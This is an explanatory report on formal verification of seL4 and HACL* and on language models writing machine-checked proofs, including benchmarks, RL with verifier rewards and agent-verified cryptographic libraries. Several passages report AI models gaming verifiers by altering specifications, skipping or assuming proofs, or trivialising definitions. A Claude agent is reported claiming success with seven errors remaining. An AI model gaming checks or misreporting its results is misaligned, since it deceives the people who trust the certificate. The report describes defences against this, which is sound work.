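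Refinement preserves both properties, so the team could prove them about the abstract specification, which meant they also held for the C code. The proof took 7.4 person-months, about a tenth of the team's estimate for a direct proof about the C code.

Confidentiality was harder to prove because it is a form of noninterference, which concerns pairs of runs. The theorem starts with two states that look the same to one partition (a group of programs). If information may flow to that partition from the one that is running, the theorem also assumes that the states look the same to the running partition. The rest of the system may differ. After one step, the two states must still look the same to the first partition.

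To prove confidentiality, the seL4 team had to change the kernel. The original scheduler could choose the next partition based on what other partitions were doing, which would have let one partition signal to another. The new scheduler runs partitions in a fixed order. The team also made the specification deterministic wherever a partition could see the outcome, so that confidentiality would carry over to the C code.

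The theorem applies only to systems that disable all interrupts except the timer's and prevent devices from accessing memory directly. Without device interrupts, drivers have to keep checking their devices for input. The model does not cover timing. *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4* (Sison, 2026) describes continuing work on a proof for the mechanism meant to close timing channels.

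### Which versions of seL4 the theorems cover

Only particular configurations of seL4 are verified. The table combines seL4's *Verified Configurations* with the project's announcements from 2026. The fast path in the table is a hand-optimised route for the most common messages.

| Configuration | Functional correctness | Integrity | Confidentiality | Binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
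| 32-bit Arm as a hypervisor | Yes | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| 64-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes, since 2026 | Not listed |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes, except the fast path | Yes | Yes | Announced, but not listed |
| 64-bit RISC-V with real-time extensions | Yes, since 2026 | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| 64-bit x86 | Yes, except the fast path | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |

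The list includes neither security theorem for x86, the architecture of most servers and many PCs. No configuration has proofs that cover kernel start-up, debugging interfaces or the hardware that restricts devices' access to memory. Among 32-bit Arm configurations, the one for the i.MX 6 processor has all the proofs, while one for the i.MX 8M Mini with floating-point support has only the proof of functional correctness.

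The company Proofcraft only recently completed the proofs for 64-bit Arm by finishing the confidentiality proof. Verification of the real-time extensions, which let critical and less critical software share a processor, is due to be completed in the third quarter of 2027, according to seL4's *Development Roadmap*.

Klein and colleagues wrote in 2009 that a verified kernel no longer needs fixes for implementation bugs. But the release notes for version 16.0.0, which seL4 (2026) published in July, list a potential kernel crash on 32-bit Arm. The kernel could perform cache maintenance on a page of memory without checking that the page was still mapped, which would cause a fault. Both seL4 papers assume that cache operations are correct, so the crash does not contradict the theorem, but it would still have stopped a machine running seL4.

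### The helicopter exercise

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, let professional attackers try to break into a system built on seL4. Its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme worked on several vehicles, including Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter that can fly without a pilot. *Hacker-Proof Code Confirmed* (Hartnett 2016, *Quanta Magazine*) describes the exercise.

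At the start of the programme, the attackers could have taken over the helicopter about as easily as a home Wi-Fi network. The engineers then divided its software into partitions and rewrote parts of it. In the summer of 2015 the attackers returned for six weeks. They started with access to one partition and knew more about the system than a real adversary could expect to, but they failed to get from that partition to flight control.

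This was a demanding test of isolation because the attackers started with one component already compromised. They could do anything inside their own partition, and the kernel had to contain them. The test also shows why a small verified kernel can be useful underneath a large amount of unverified software.

But six weeks without a break-in is a test result, and it has the weakness that Dijkstra described. Another team, or the same team with more time, might have succeeded. The exercise also doesn't show how much seL4's proofs contributed compared with the new architecture and the rewritten software, because nobody tested the same partitions on an unverified microkernel. And the result doesn't cover attacks that need no software flaw, such as jamming the radio link or sending false GPS signals.

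### What seL4 cost

The usual figure for seL4 is 20 person-years, which press reports sometimes turn into twenty years. The kernel's design and correctness proof ran from April 2005 to July 2009, a little over four years, with many people working in parallel. The 2014 paper breaks down the effort:

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Design, Haskell prototype and C code | 2.2 |
| General tools, proof libraries and automation | 9 |
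| The two formal specifications | 0.5 |
| Proof that the executable specification refines the abstract one | 8 |
| Proof that the C code refines the executable specification | 3 |
| Fast path | 0.4 |
| Integrity and confidentiality | 4.1 |
| Binary | 2 |
| A formal model of a system's initial access rights | 2 |

The 20 person-years cover the tools, the specifications and the two refinement proofs, but not the design, the code or anything the team proved after 2009. All the rows add up to about 31 person-years.

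Within the larger refinement proof, 80% of the effort went into invariants, which are statements about the kernel's data that every system call must preserve. The team proved more than 150 of them across the levels. For example, if an object x refers to an object y, then x can be reached from y. The kernel relies on this to remove every remaining reference to an object when deleting it.

The complete proof had about 200,000 lines in 2009, including libraries and generated parts, or roughly 23 for each line of C. The fast path, which the team verified later with most of the tools in place, has a similar ratio, with 5,913 lines of proof for 287 lines of C. By 2014 the proofs and specifications had grown to 480,000 lines.

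In return, the proof uncovered 144 defects in the C code, in addition to the 16 that student projects and a port to x86 had found before verification began in earnest. Most of the 144 were typos, misreadings of the specification or incomplete updates, and many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. In one case, the interrupt controller returned 0xFF when no interrupt was active, but one place in the code compared the result with zero.

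Whether this was expensive depends on the comparison. The kernel and its correctness proof cost $362 per line of code, while an industry rule of thumb for software certified to a high security standard is $1,000 per line. The 2009 paper gave that figure as $10,000, which Klein and colleagues corrected in 2014 as an "embarrassing typo". They also estimated that a second kernel of this kind would take 8 person-years including the proof, twice the effort of ordinary development. But their figure for ordinary development, 4 person-years, comes from a formula based on the number of lines. Designing and writing seL4 took 2.2 person-years, so by that measure the proof would more than triple the effort.

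### HACL*: from a standard to readable C

HACL*, a library of cryptographic code, took less work to verify than seL4. Zinzindohoué, Bhargavan and colleagues (2017) introduced it with the ChaCha20 cipher, the Poly1305 authenticator, SHA-2 hashes, the Curve25519 key exchange and Ed25519 signatures. The developers first write a specification in F* that follows the published standard. They then write an efficient version in Low* and prove that it computes the same function. A compiler removes the proofs and produces C code that people can read and review.

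One step of ChaCha20 shows what the proof covers. The cipher works on an array of sixteen 32-bit words. The step adds word b to word a, combines the result with word d by exclusive or, and rotates the bits of d by s places. Slightly simplified, its contract in Low* is:

```
val line: st:state -> a:index -> b:index -> d:index -> s:rotval -> Stack unit
  (requires fun h -> live h st /\ a <> d)
  (ensures  fun h0 _ h1 -> modifies (loc st) h0 h1 /\
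              as_seq h1 st == Spec.line a b d s (as_seq h0 st))
```

Here h0 and h1 are the memory before and after the call. The C code for a rotation by 16 places amounts to this:

```
uint32_t x = st[a] + st[b];
uint32_t y = st[d] ^ x;
st[a] = x;
st[d] = y << 16 | y >> 16;
```

The contract contains all three properties that the developers proved for the library. Memory safety follows from the condition that the array is live and from the type `index`, which allows only the numbers 0 to 15. The `modifies` clause limits the function's changes to this array. The last line expresses functional correctness by requiring the array's new contents to equal what the specification computes from the old ones. The condition that a and d differ is necessary because otherwise the specification would use the updated word in its second operation, while the C code would use the old one. Secret independence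 comes from the words inside `state`, which have a secret type like the `limb` of Protzenko and colleagues.

The 2017 HACL* library had about 7,000 lines of C, compiled from about 23,000 lines of F*. The specifications took up only about 800 lines. For ciphers and hashes, Zinzindohoué and colleagues report around two lines of proof per line of code and about one person-week for each algorithm. Poly1305, Curve25519 and Ed25519, which calculate with numbers that span several machine words, needed up to six lines of proof per line of code and took several person-months.

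These ratios are far below seL4's 23, though the two projects count differently, since seL4's figure includes general libraries. The difference is partly due to the tools, because F* passes most proof obligations to the solver Z3, whereas the seL4 team guided its proofs in Isabelle by hand. HACL*'s code is also easier to reason about. A hash function reads its input, computes and stops, so it has no counterpart to the 150 invariants that every seL4 system call must preserve.

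### Speed and adoption

Neither project gave up much speed. seL4 delivered a message in 224 processor cycles through its fast path, compared with 206 for a related kernel that used hand-written assembly. On 64-bit machines, HACL* was about as fast as the best C code in OpenSSL and libsodium, two widely used libraries. It was between 1.1 and 5.7 times slower than the fastest hand-optimised assembly, which uses special instructions to process several words at once. Later versions of HACL* narrowed this gap by generating code that also uses such instructions.

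Mozilla put the HACL* version of Curve25519 into Firefox 57 in 2017 and reported that it ran about 20% faster than the code it replaced. Linux kernel developers adopted the 64-bit HACL* code for Curve25519 around the beginning of 2020, when they were preparing to include WireGuard, a program for private network connections.

Python adopted code from HACL* after a vulnerability of the kind that such proofs exclude. In 2022 Nicky Mouha disclosed a buffer overflow in a SHA-3 implementation that the hash algorithm's designers had written and Python had included. Python 3.12, released in 2023, replaced its built-in code for MD5, SHA-1, SHA-2 and SHA-3 with code from HACL*, and Python 3.14 added a verified version of HMAC, which authenticates messages with a hash and a key. Many Python installations still compute these hashes with OpenSSL and use the built-in versions only when OpenSSL does not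 provide them.

Firefox, Linux and Python each took individual C files from HACL* rather than the whole library. This made adoption easy, because their developers could build the code without F* or any knowledge of proofs. It also means that building these projects does not recheck the proofs, so anyone who wants the certificate has to run the verifier on the HACL* sources.

### What made the proofs feasible

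Both teams wrote their code with the proof in mind from the start. The seL4 team avoided features of C that complicate reasoning, such as `goto`, calls through function pointers, and pointers to local variables. seL4 runs with interrupts mostly switched off and checks for them at a few chosen points, so the proof does not have to cover an interruption after every instruction. Programs outside the kernel decide how to allocate memory, and the proof covers only the kernel's allocation mechanism. In HACL*, several algorithms share one verified library for large-number arithmetic. Neither project shows that a large existing C program can be proved correct without changes.

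HACL*'s specifications also changed little. SHA-256 is a fixed standard, so its proof can stay the same for as long as the code does. seL4 had no such standard, and its team had to repair proofs after late changes. After finishing the first refinement proof, they added a new kind of capability that a program can use once to reply to a message. The change affected less than 5% of the code, but it broke assumptions about capabilities throughout the kernel. Repairing the proofs took about one person-year, or 17% of the original proof effort.

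Expert labour was the scarcest input. The seL4 team included specialists in operating systems and in Isabelle, and spent 9 person-years developing new tools and libraries. The HACL* developers worked alongside the people building F* and its compiler to C. Few organisations could assemble such teams. In 2014, Klein and colleagues expected verified software to become competitive in cost with ordinary software if greater automation could halve the cost of verification again.

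## How language models write proofs that a verifier accepts

Much of the expert labour behind seL4 and HACL* went into text that never runs, including invariants, assertions (facts claimed at one point in the code) and lemmas (separately proved facts that other proofs can use). Language models can write all of these. They usually make mistakes at first, but the verifier catches them, and the model can use its error messages to try again.

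### The generate-check-repair loop

The loop starts with a file that contains a specification, often some code, and gaps where the proof should be. The model fills the gaps. The verifier generates the proof obligations and tries to prove each one. If some fail, it reports which ones and on which lines, and the model uses this report to revise the file. The loop ends when the verifier accepts the file or the budget runs out.

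*AxDafny* (Breen, Letson et al., 2026) describes a typical proof-writing loop for Dafny. One model proposes a complete file. A program then checks that every clause of the original contracts is still there and that the file contains no command telling Dafny to skip a proof. Next, Dafny tries to verify the file, and for some failed obligations it can supply values that make them false. A second model looks for subtler tricks, such as a rewritten definition that makes the goal trivial. If the file fails, the first model receives its previous attempt, the feedback, and a running summary of lessons from earlier attempts, then tries again, up to a total of 20 attempts.

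Breen and colleagues tested this loop on DafnyBench, a set of 782 verified programs with their invariants and assertions removed, which the model has to restore. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 68.5% of the programs in a single attempt and on 92.7% in the loop. Most of the gain came in the first five rounds. In *VeruSAGE-Bench*, Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues (2025) saw the same dependence on feedback in Verus. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 eventually solved 81% of their tasks, but its first proof was correct in only 3%.

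The model benefits from seeing the error messages as well as learning whether its attempt passed. In *Inductive Deductive Synthesis*, Agarwal, Krentsel and colleagues (2026) withheld the messages from their agent and told it only whether each attempt had passed. The agent then solved 110 of the 189 Lean programming tasks in VERINA, down from 176.

### A loop invariant that is too weak

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *KVERUS*, give an example of one such repair. A Rust function checks whether the list `sub` occurs inside the list `main` by trying each starting position in turn. Its precondition says that `sub` is no longer than `main`. The model wrote this loop, shown here without its body:

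```
while index <= (main.len() - sub.len())
    invariant
        0 <= index <= main.len() - sub.len() + 1,
    decreases main.len() - sub.len() + 1 - index,
```

The `decreases` line names a quantity that shrinks with every pass, which proves that the loop ends. Verus rejected the loop with the message "possible arithmetic underflow/overflow" and pointed to the subtraction in the loop condition. Rust stores lengths as unsigned integers, so the program may not compute a negative difference. With m and s for the lengths of `main` and `sub`, and i for `index`, the obligation is:

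for all i, m and s ≥ 0: (0 ≤ i and i ≤ m − s + 1) implies m − s ≥ 0

This is false for m = 2, s = 3 and i = 0. The invariant then says 0 ≤ 0 ≤ 0, which is true, but 2 − 3 is negative. (Inside an invariant Verus calculates with ordinary integers, so the subtraction there is harmless.)

The precondition excludes this case, but Verus checks a loop separately from the function around it, and the loop knows only what its invariant states. KVerus, the tool that Liu and colleagues built, classified the error as a loop problem and retrieved the passage of the Verus documentation that explains this rule. It then asked the model for a minimal change that left the contract alone. The model added one line to the invariant:

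```
        sub.len() <= main.len(),
```

The left-hand side of the obligation now includes s ≤ m, so the formula is true. The new line must also be a valid invariant. It holds on entry because of the precondition, and every pass preserves it because the loop changes neither list.

A proof of functional correctness would also need a loop invariant stating that `sub` does not match at any position before `index`. The proof uses this invariant to show that `sub` occurs nowhere in `main` when the function returns `false`. For each such invariant, the verifier can reject the proof again and the model then has to repair it.

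In F*, a function's contract is part of its type, so the model cannot separate the proof from the code this neatly. In the ChaCha20 step from HACL*, for example, positions have the type `index` (0 to 15). If a model writes a call with the position i + 1, where i has type `index`, F* rejects the call as a type error because i could be 15. The model has to establish that i < 15, for instance by testing it before the call or by giving i a narrower type. According to Yang and colleagues, early work on F* relied on prompting and simple retrieval of related material.

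### Fixed procedures and coding agents

Early tools prescribed how the model should repair a proof. AutoVerus, which several members of Yang's team had built, chose a specialised prompt for each type of error and kept whichever version of the file had the fewest errors. With such methods, models as old as GPT-4o could score above 70% on Verus-Bench, a set of 150 small programs. But AutoVerus with OpenAI's o4-mini reached only 20% on VeruSAGE-Bench, whose 849 tasks come from operating systems, storage systems and other real projects.

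The number of errors is a poor measure of progress on harder proofs. An expert who cannot prove a claim directly may split it into three easier claims, which temporarily turns one error into three. AutoVerus would discard that step because the error count rises. In its successor, VeruSAGE, a planning model chooses among more than 16 specialised prompts. After a split, VeruSAGE allows new errors as long as they are within the part that the model split.

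Yang and colleagues compared VeruSAGE with general-purpose coding agents, which let a model edit files and run tools over many steps. The agents got a short prompt, Verus, a copy of its standard library, and a program that detects forbidden changes. VeruSAGE raised the weaker models' scores, from 17% to 41% for o4-mini and from 50% to 56% for GPT-5. But Sonnet 4.5 scored only 67% with VeruSAGE, compared with 81% as a coding agent. In one task, Sonnet 4.5 needed ten small steps under VeruSAGE and ran past the 20-minute limit. As a coding agent, it added 53 lines at once and finished on its third try, after two and a half minutes.

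The choice of model affected success more than the procedure it followed. As coding agents, models solved between 17% and 94% of the tasks, with Claude Opus 4.5 solving the most. Switching a model between a coding agent and VeruSAGE changed its success rate by at most 24 percentage points.

### Finding the right context in a large project

The specification for a task averages 8 lines in Verus-Bench but 498 in VeruSAGE-Bench, because a function in an operating system refers to many data structures defined in other files. A model given only one file lacks the definitions it needs, but a prompt with the whole project is expensive and makes the useful parts hard to find.

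KVerus chooses what to include in the prompt by following references in the code. It builds a graph with a node for every function, type and definition in the project, and an edge from each node to everything it references. When a function needs a proof, KVerus includes everything within three edges of that function.

KVerus also searches for lemmas the project has already proved. For example, one lemma in Verus's library states that if a < b · c, then a / b < c. SMT solvers are weak at multiplication and division of variables, so a proof about memory addresses may fail unless it cites this lemma. Lemmas written for one project often lack the explanatory comments common in the library, so KVerus has a model describe each undocumented lemma in a sentence, then searches those descriptions for lemmas that fit the current goal.

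Liu and colleagues tested these additions on 359 tasks from three projects with Claude Sonnet 4. KVerus solved 51.0% of them, counting a task as solved if any of three runs succeeded. The same model with repeated prompting and error messages, but without the retrieved material, solved 4.5%. In one project, the memory manager CortenMM from the Rust operating system Asterinas, KVerus solved 52 of 166 tasks, but only 10 without the dependency graph and 7 without the lemma search. On small single-file programs, removing either made little difference.

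Sometimes a proof needs a lemma that does not exist yet, and the model has to work out how to split the goal. Yang and colleagues measured this on 460 tasks whose human proofs use lemmas, first letting the model cite those lemmas without seeing their proofs, and then withholding them. Without the lemmas, Opus 4.5's success rate fell from 92% to 87%, and Sonnet 4.5's from 71% to 57%. The drop was much larger for the controller from Anvil, a project that verifies software for managing clusters of machines. Opus 4.5 proved 83% of all the Anvil controller tasks with the lemmas, but 41% of the 58 lemma-dependent ones without them.

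Anvil's proofs are hard partly because they need invariants stronger than the fact to be proved. For example, suppose x and y start at 0, and each pass of a loop sets x to x + y and then y to y + 1. The claim "x is never negative" is true, but it does not work as an invariant. If all we know is x ≥ 0, then y could be −5 and the next pass could make x negative. The stronger claim "neither x nor y is ever negative" works because each pass preserves it. In a small loop, the need for the extra condition on y is obvious, but finding such conditions in a system with thousands of lines of specification is still an open research problem.

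### Writing the code together with the proof

In the tasks above, the code already exists. A model that starts from a specification alone must write the code as well as the proof, but it can choose code that is easy to verify.

The system built by Agarwal and colleagues uses Rocq, which accepts a file with unfinished parts as long as the programmer marks them with the word `Admitted`. For example, a specification might require that a new counter reads 0 and that each increment raises the reading by 1. An agent might represent the count as the length of a list, define how to create and read the counter, and leave the increment and its proof as `Admitted`. Rocq checks that the pieces written so far fit together. The agent then defines the increment as adding one element to the list and proves that this raises the reading by 1. If progress stalls, the agent returns to an earlier version, or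 another agent suggests a new lemma or a different design.

The system was tested on seven specifications of distributed key-value stores, databases that keep copies of their data on several machines. Each specification states what clients may observe, for example that a client who writes a value will see that value in later reads. The system produced verified implementations for all seven, taking an average of 6.8 hours and $106 each. Two commercial coding agents, Codex with GPT-5.4 and Claude Code with Opus 4.6, each succeeded on two with the same prompt and budget.

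One of the harder specifications came from Chapar, an earlier project where experts needed 9 to 12 months for such a proof. The agent first stored all the data on each machine as one large object. The proof then had to cover every key and every message together, and the agent got stuck. It started again with a separate small table for each key, which split the proof into one easy case per key. When Agarwal and colleagues made the agent finalize the code before starting the proof, it succeeded in most of its runs on only one of the seven specifications. This evidence is narrow, since all seven specifications concern the same kind of program and Agarwal's team helped write six of them, but the seL4 and HACL* teams also relied on designing their code to make it easier to prove.

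On small programs, writing both the code and the proof does not seem to be harder for strong models than writing the proof alone. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks of both kinds made from DafnyBench. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 95.4% of the proof-only tasks and 97.6% of those that also required the code. The two sets of programs differ slightly, so the two-point difference means little.

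If the specification doesn't limit running time, a model that is free to choose any algorithm may choose a slow one. Breen and colleagues translated 250 programming-competition problems into Dafny, and their loop verified solutions to 56.4% of them. They ran the 127 verified solutions to the easy and medium problems against the original competition tests. Only 38 passed, while 83 ran out of time and 6 ran out of memory, but none gave a wrong answer. The solutions were slow partly because they were translated from Dafny into Python, and partly because the model chose simple, slow algorithms that are easier to prove correct.

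### Training a model with the verifier as reward

The systems described so far leave the model unchanged. Reinforcement learning instead adjusts the model to produce more attempts that earn a high reward. For ordinary code, the reward usually comes from tests, and a model can learn to pass them with incorrect code. A verifier is a better source of reward, but Ma and colleagues had to solve two problems before they could use one.

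The reward has to distinguish between failures. For each task their method samples a group of up to eight attempts and rewards each one relative to the others:

advantage of an attempt = (its reward − the group's mean) / the group's standard deviation

If every attempt fails and a failure is worth 0, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that task. Ma and colleagues therefore gave partial credit for each obligation that an attempt proves. They sort the obligations into categories such as postconditions and array bounds, compute the proved share r in each category, and take an average with weights w:

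partial credit = sum of (w × r) / sum of w

When the model writes code, postconditions have a weight of 1 and array bounds have a weight of 0.5. An attempt that proves two of three postconditions and all its bounds scores (1 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 1) / 1.5, or about 0.78. The list of obligations is fixed before the attempt starts, so the model cannot raise the share it proves by adding trivial ones.

The reward must also discourage cheating. A complete proof earns a bonus of 2 points. An attempt that alters the specification forfeits the bonus and loses 1 point, and one that assumes what it should prove loses 3. Both therefore score below a partial proof that does neither.

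Ma and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's open model Qwen3.6 with a reward that gave partial credit. On DafnyBench programs outside the training set, its success rate at writing both code and proof rose from 66.1% to 93.5%. A pass-or-fail reward raised the rate only to 71.0%. Training the model to imitate finished proofs lowered it to 53.2%, perhaps because a finished proof does not show how to recover from a failed one. When the model had to write only the proof, the two rewards gave similar success rates, 76.7% with partial credit and 75.2% with pass or fail.

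The 93.5% is probably somewhat too high, because Ma and colleagues saved many versions of the model during training and reported the one that did best on the same held-out programs. They did this for every training method, so the comparison between methods is more reliable than the figure. The model also had help from a second model trained only to write proofs, and without it the rate was 88.7%. Some of the skill carried over to Verus, a language absent from the training, where the rate on a set of small programs rose from 17.2% to 36.6%.

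### When the model also writes the specification

All these tasks supply a specification and forbid changes to it. If the model also has to write the specification, passing the verifier no longer shows that it is solving the right problem. When Dafny cannot prove a postcondition, a model with a fixed specification has to improve the code or the proof, but a model that wrote its own can delete the postcondition, and Dafny will accept the file. AxDafny and the training method of Ma and colleagues prevent this by comparing the submitted specification with the original, which is impossible when the model writes the specification itself because there is no original.

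Verification exposes specifications that are too strong to be true, because nobody can prove them. Yang and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 some unfinished proofs from Atmosphere, an operating system that its developers were still verifying. The model completed the proofs for all ten open lemmas in one file and for 23 of 25 functions elsewhere. It also pointed out that five of the lemmas needed correcting, and the human experts agreed. One of the five was that removing the first element of a non-empty list always leaves a list that doesn't contain that element. After several failed proofs, the model found the counterexample [1, 1] and added the condition that the list has no duplicates.

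A verifier can accept a proof even when the specification claims too little. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) used language models to translate specifications between Dafny, Verus and Lean. They then inspected by hand a sample of the solutions that had passed the verifier. About 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations.

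In larger programs, the model must also divide a goal among many functions. Each function needs a contract that its body can satisfy and that is strong enough for its callers to be verified. Consider a search function that returns the position of an element in an array of length n, or n if the element is absent. Its contract guarantees a result from 0 to n. A caller that reads the array at that position without first testing it will fail verification, because the result may be n. The verifier reports the error in the caller, and the model has to decide whether to add a test there or strengthen the search function's contract. Models that prove individual functions well may still be poor at this. Yang and colleagues write that they have no evidence that models can break down a project's overall goal into the right contracts and lemmas while also fixing bugs in the code.

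### What the benchmark rates measure

Bursuc and colleagues published the largest of these benchmarks, with 12,504 specifications, in September 2025. For each specification, the model has to write both the code and the proof, a task they call "vericoding". The headline success rates were 82% for Dafny, 44% for Verus and 27% for Lean, but these count a task as solved if any of nine models solved it. The best single models did considerably worse, as the table shows.

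| Benchmark | What the model writes | Model | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vericoding, Dafny (Bursuc and colleagues) | Code and proof | Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.5% |
| Vericoding, Verus | Code and proof | GPT-5 | 30.9% |
| Vericoding, Lean | Code and proof | GPT-5 | 17.9% |
| VeruSAGE-Bench (Yang and colleagues) | Proof | o4-mini | 17% |
| VeruSAGE-Bench | Proof | Claude Opus 4.5 | 94% |
| Three whole projects (Liu and colleagues) | Proof | Claude Sonnet 4 with KVerus, any of three runs | 51.0% |
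| DafnyBench (Breen and colleagues) | Proof | Gemini 3.1 Pro with AxDafny | 92.7% |
| DafnyBench, held-out part (Ma and colleagues) | Code and proof | Claude Opus 4.7 | 97.6% |

The differences in results between languages probably reflect the models' training and the set-up as much as the languages themselves. Bursuc and colleagues suggest that models learned Lean mainly from mathematics. Their set-up also let a model see the state of its Lean proof only five times per task, whereas a human user sees it constantly. Verus requires proofs about machine integers, which can overflow, while Dafny's integers have no size limit.

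Success also depends on the subject. The vericoding benchmark includes 62 tasks on arithmetic with large numbers, the kind of code that made Poly1305 and Curve25519 the most laborious parts of HACL*. A typical task is to add two numbers stored as lists of bits and prove that the result represents their sum. Each model had ten attempts on these tasks instead of the usual five, but the nine models together solved only 48.4% in Dafny, 12.9% in Lean and 4.8% in Verus. An average over all subjects would therefore have poorly predicted success on a cryptographic library, though newer models may do much better.

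Small differences in set-up can matter more than differences between models. Liu and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both ran Claude Sonnet 4 on 89 tasks from a verified memory allocator, apparently the same ones. It solved 1 task with repeated prompting, 50 (56%) with KVerus, and 75% as a coding agent with all the relevant definitions gathered into one file. The prompted model mainly lacked knowledge of current Verus. When Liu and colleagues removed the Verus documentation from KVerus, it solved 2 tasks instead of 50.

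Some of the success could come from memorization. DafnyBench draws partly on public code from GitHub, so models may have seen its programs together with their proofs. For VeruSAGE-Bench, Yang and colleagues checked for memorization using the tasks from Atmosphere, whose code was not yet public when they obtained it. Opus 4.5 solved 93% of these, about the same as its overall rate. Sonnet 4.5's proofs also shared few lines with the human ones, with a median overlap of 6.5%. This is good evidence against copying for those two models. Atmosphere has since become public, so the same test may not work for newer models.

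A model's success rate per function is also a poor guide to whether it can finish a whole project. A certificate that a program never reads outside its arrays has to cover every function that accesses an array. At its 94% average, Opus 4.5 would leave about 12 functions unproved in a program with 200, and at its rate for the Anvil controller, it would leave 34. These would tend to be the hardest functions, and people would have to prove them or rewrite the code.

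The benchmarks also leave out much of the work that an unverified codebase requires. Their tasks mostly come from programs that experts had already verified, so the code is known to be provable and the contracts are known to fit together. In CortenMM, an unfinished project, KVerus proved that 10 of 15 operations preserve the system's invariants. The engineers examined the other five and found errors in the specifications. For one of the five, a human expert had to add two missing conditions before a proof was possible.

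## Security software verified with AI agents

In 2026, four projects applied agents to whole libraries and protocols instead of benchmark tasks. CryptoProver wrote a new proof for an elliptic-curve library, and Microsoft verified parts of its cryptographic library SymCrypt. Tobias Philipp had agents write and verify a collection of security programs in SPARK. Google DeepMind verified the library that encrypts Signal's messages. The projects report taking hours or weeks, far less than the years spent on seL4, but the four projects proved very different theorems, and people gave the agents very different amounts of material to start from.

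### CryptoProver: a new proof for curve25519-dalek

Signal relies on curve25519-dalek, a Rust library for arithmetic on an elliptic curve. Three people had already verified it in Verus over five months. In *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*, Sun, Fong and colleagues (2026) deleted much of that proof and had their system, CryptoProver, write a new one without changing the executable code.

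The theorem is functional correctness. The library calculates modulo P = 2^255 − 19 and spreads each number over several machine words. A simplified contract for addition is:

```
as_nat(field_add(a, b)) == (as_nat(a) + as_nat(b)) % P
```

The function `as_nat` converts the stored words into the number they represent, so the contract requires the code to match ordinary addition modulo P. Other contracts describe operations on curve points, such as `compress`, which encodes a point as bytes. People wrote the contracts for the public functions, and the agent could not change them.

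Proving a public contract from the basic facts of arithmetic takes many intermediate lemmas. Sun and colleagues removed these lemmas from four modules, so the agent had to decide what to state as well as how to prove it. A bad choice can waste time but cannot weaken the final theorem, because Verus still has to derive the public contracts from whatever the agent stated. In one run, the agent stated a lemma about the Ristretto encoding of points that fails for x = 0 and y = P + 1. This y equals 1 modulo P but is a different integer, and the lemma did not require numbers to be in reduced form. The proof could never succeed, because the system did not yet let the agent revise its own lemmas between rounds. Sun and colleagues then changed the system to allow such corrections.

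The finished proof has 196 proof functions, compared with 235 in the human version, and about half as many lines. The agent did more than reconstruct the deleted text, since 108 of its functions have no human counterpart. Verus checked the whole library and found no errors. The proof depends on 48 axioms, all from the material people supplied.

With Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the run took 11.4 hours and cost $466.99 in model fees. Claude Opus 4.8 also succeeded, but took 62.3 hours and cost $856.55. Sun and colleagues then tried Fable 5 on the same task as a plain coding agent, without CryptoProver's control program, search tools and checks. It stopped after 7.4 hours and $1,117.17 in fees, and claimed success with seven errors remaining. Each result comes from a single run, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

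The theorem does not cover timing leaks, the security of the algorithms themselves, or whether the public contracts say enough.

### Why 11.4 hours and five months are not comparable

Sun and colleagues warn against inferring a speed-up of a few hundred times from the two figures. The five months are calendar time, and nobody measured how many hours the three people worked. The 11.4 hours were counted only after people had supplied most of what surrounds the proof.

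The agent received the public contracts and the definitions they use. It also received a trusted library of facts about arithmetic modulo P, which it could cite without proving. In HACL*, large-number arithmetic made Curve25519 take months instead of a week, so the agent started with part of the laborious work done. People also divided the task into modules and chose the order in which to prove them. The remaining code still called the deleted lemmas by name, so the agent could see which ones to write and which ones other proofs needed most.

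Sun and colleagues had also tuned the system's prompts, tools and checks on curve25519-dalek, including during an earlier $1,452 campaign in which some reported proofs turned out to be false.

In a separate experiment, Sun and colleagues kept every lemma's statement but removed the proofs throughout the trusted library, including those of the arithmetic facts. Opus 4.8 proved 1,430 of 1,433 obligations for $748.02, including five that the human version had left open. So the agent can prove most of the arithmetic too, once someone has stated the right lemmas. Neither experiment measures the cost of writing the public contracts and the definitions behind them.

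Sun and colleagues then applied CryptoProver to a second library, RustCrypto's `chacha20` package, which the proxy program Shadowsocks uses. This code had no earlier proof. People wrote a formal version of the ChaCha20 standard, and CryptoProver with Opus 4.8 took 15 minutes and $4.14 to prove that the code matches it. Verifying a cipher for HACL* took about one person-week, although that included writing the code.

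The `chacha20` run is better evidence that the method transfers, because there was no human proof to take lemmas or their names from. But the program is small. Verus reported 13 verified items for it, compared with 2,031 for curve25519-dalek. The proof also covers only the portable version of the code, not the versions that use SIMD instructions, which process several words at once. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they chose both libraries because they suited the experiment, and that the method may do worse on an unfamiliar one.

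### SymCrypt: Rust translated into Lean

SymCrypt is the main cryptographic library of Windows and Azure Linux. Most of it is in C and assembly, and Microsoft is gradually moving it to Rust. In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026) verify the Rust code as SymCrypt's engineers wrote it.

The tool Aeneas translates the Rust code into Lean functions that have no memory or pointers. Where a Rust function changes an array in place, the Lean function takes the old array and returns a new one. Rust's ownership rules make this possible because they prevent one part of a program from changing data while another part is using it. The theorems are about the Lean functions, so they apply to the Rust code only if the translation is correct.

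Ho and colleagues illustrate the method with a simplified function from ML-KEM, a standard for agreeing on keys that should withstand quantum computers. ML-KEM calculates modulo Q = 3329. Division is slow and its timing can leak secrets, so the code multiplies by R = 1,290,168, which is 2^32 / Q rounded up, and then shifts:

```
fn reduce(x: &mut u64) {
    let quotient = (*x * R) >> 32;
    *x = *x - quotient * Q;
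}
```

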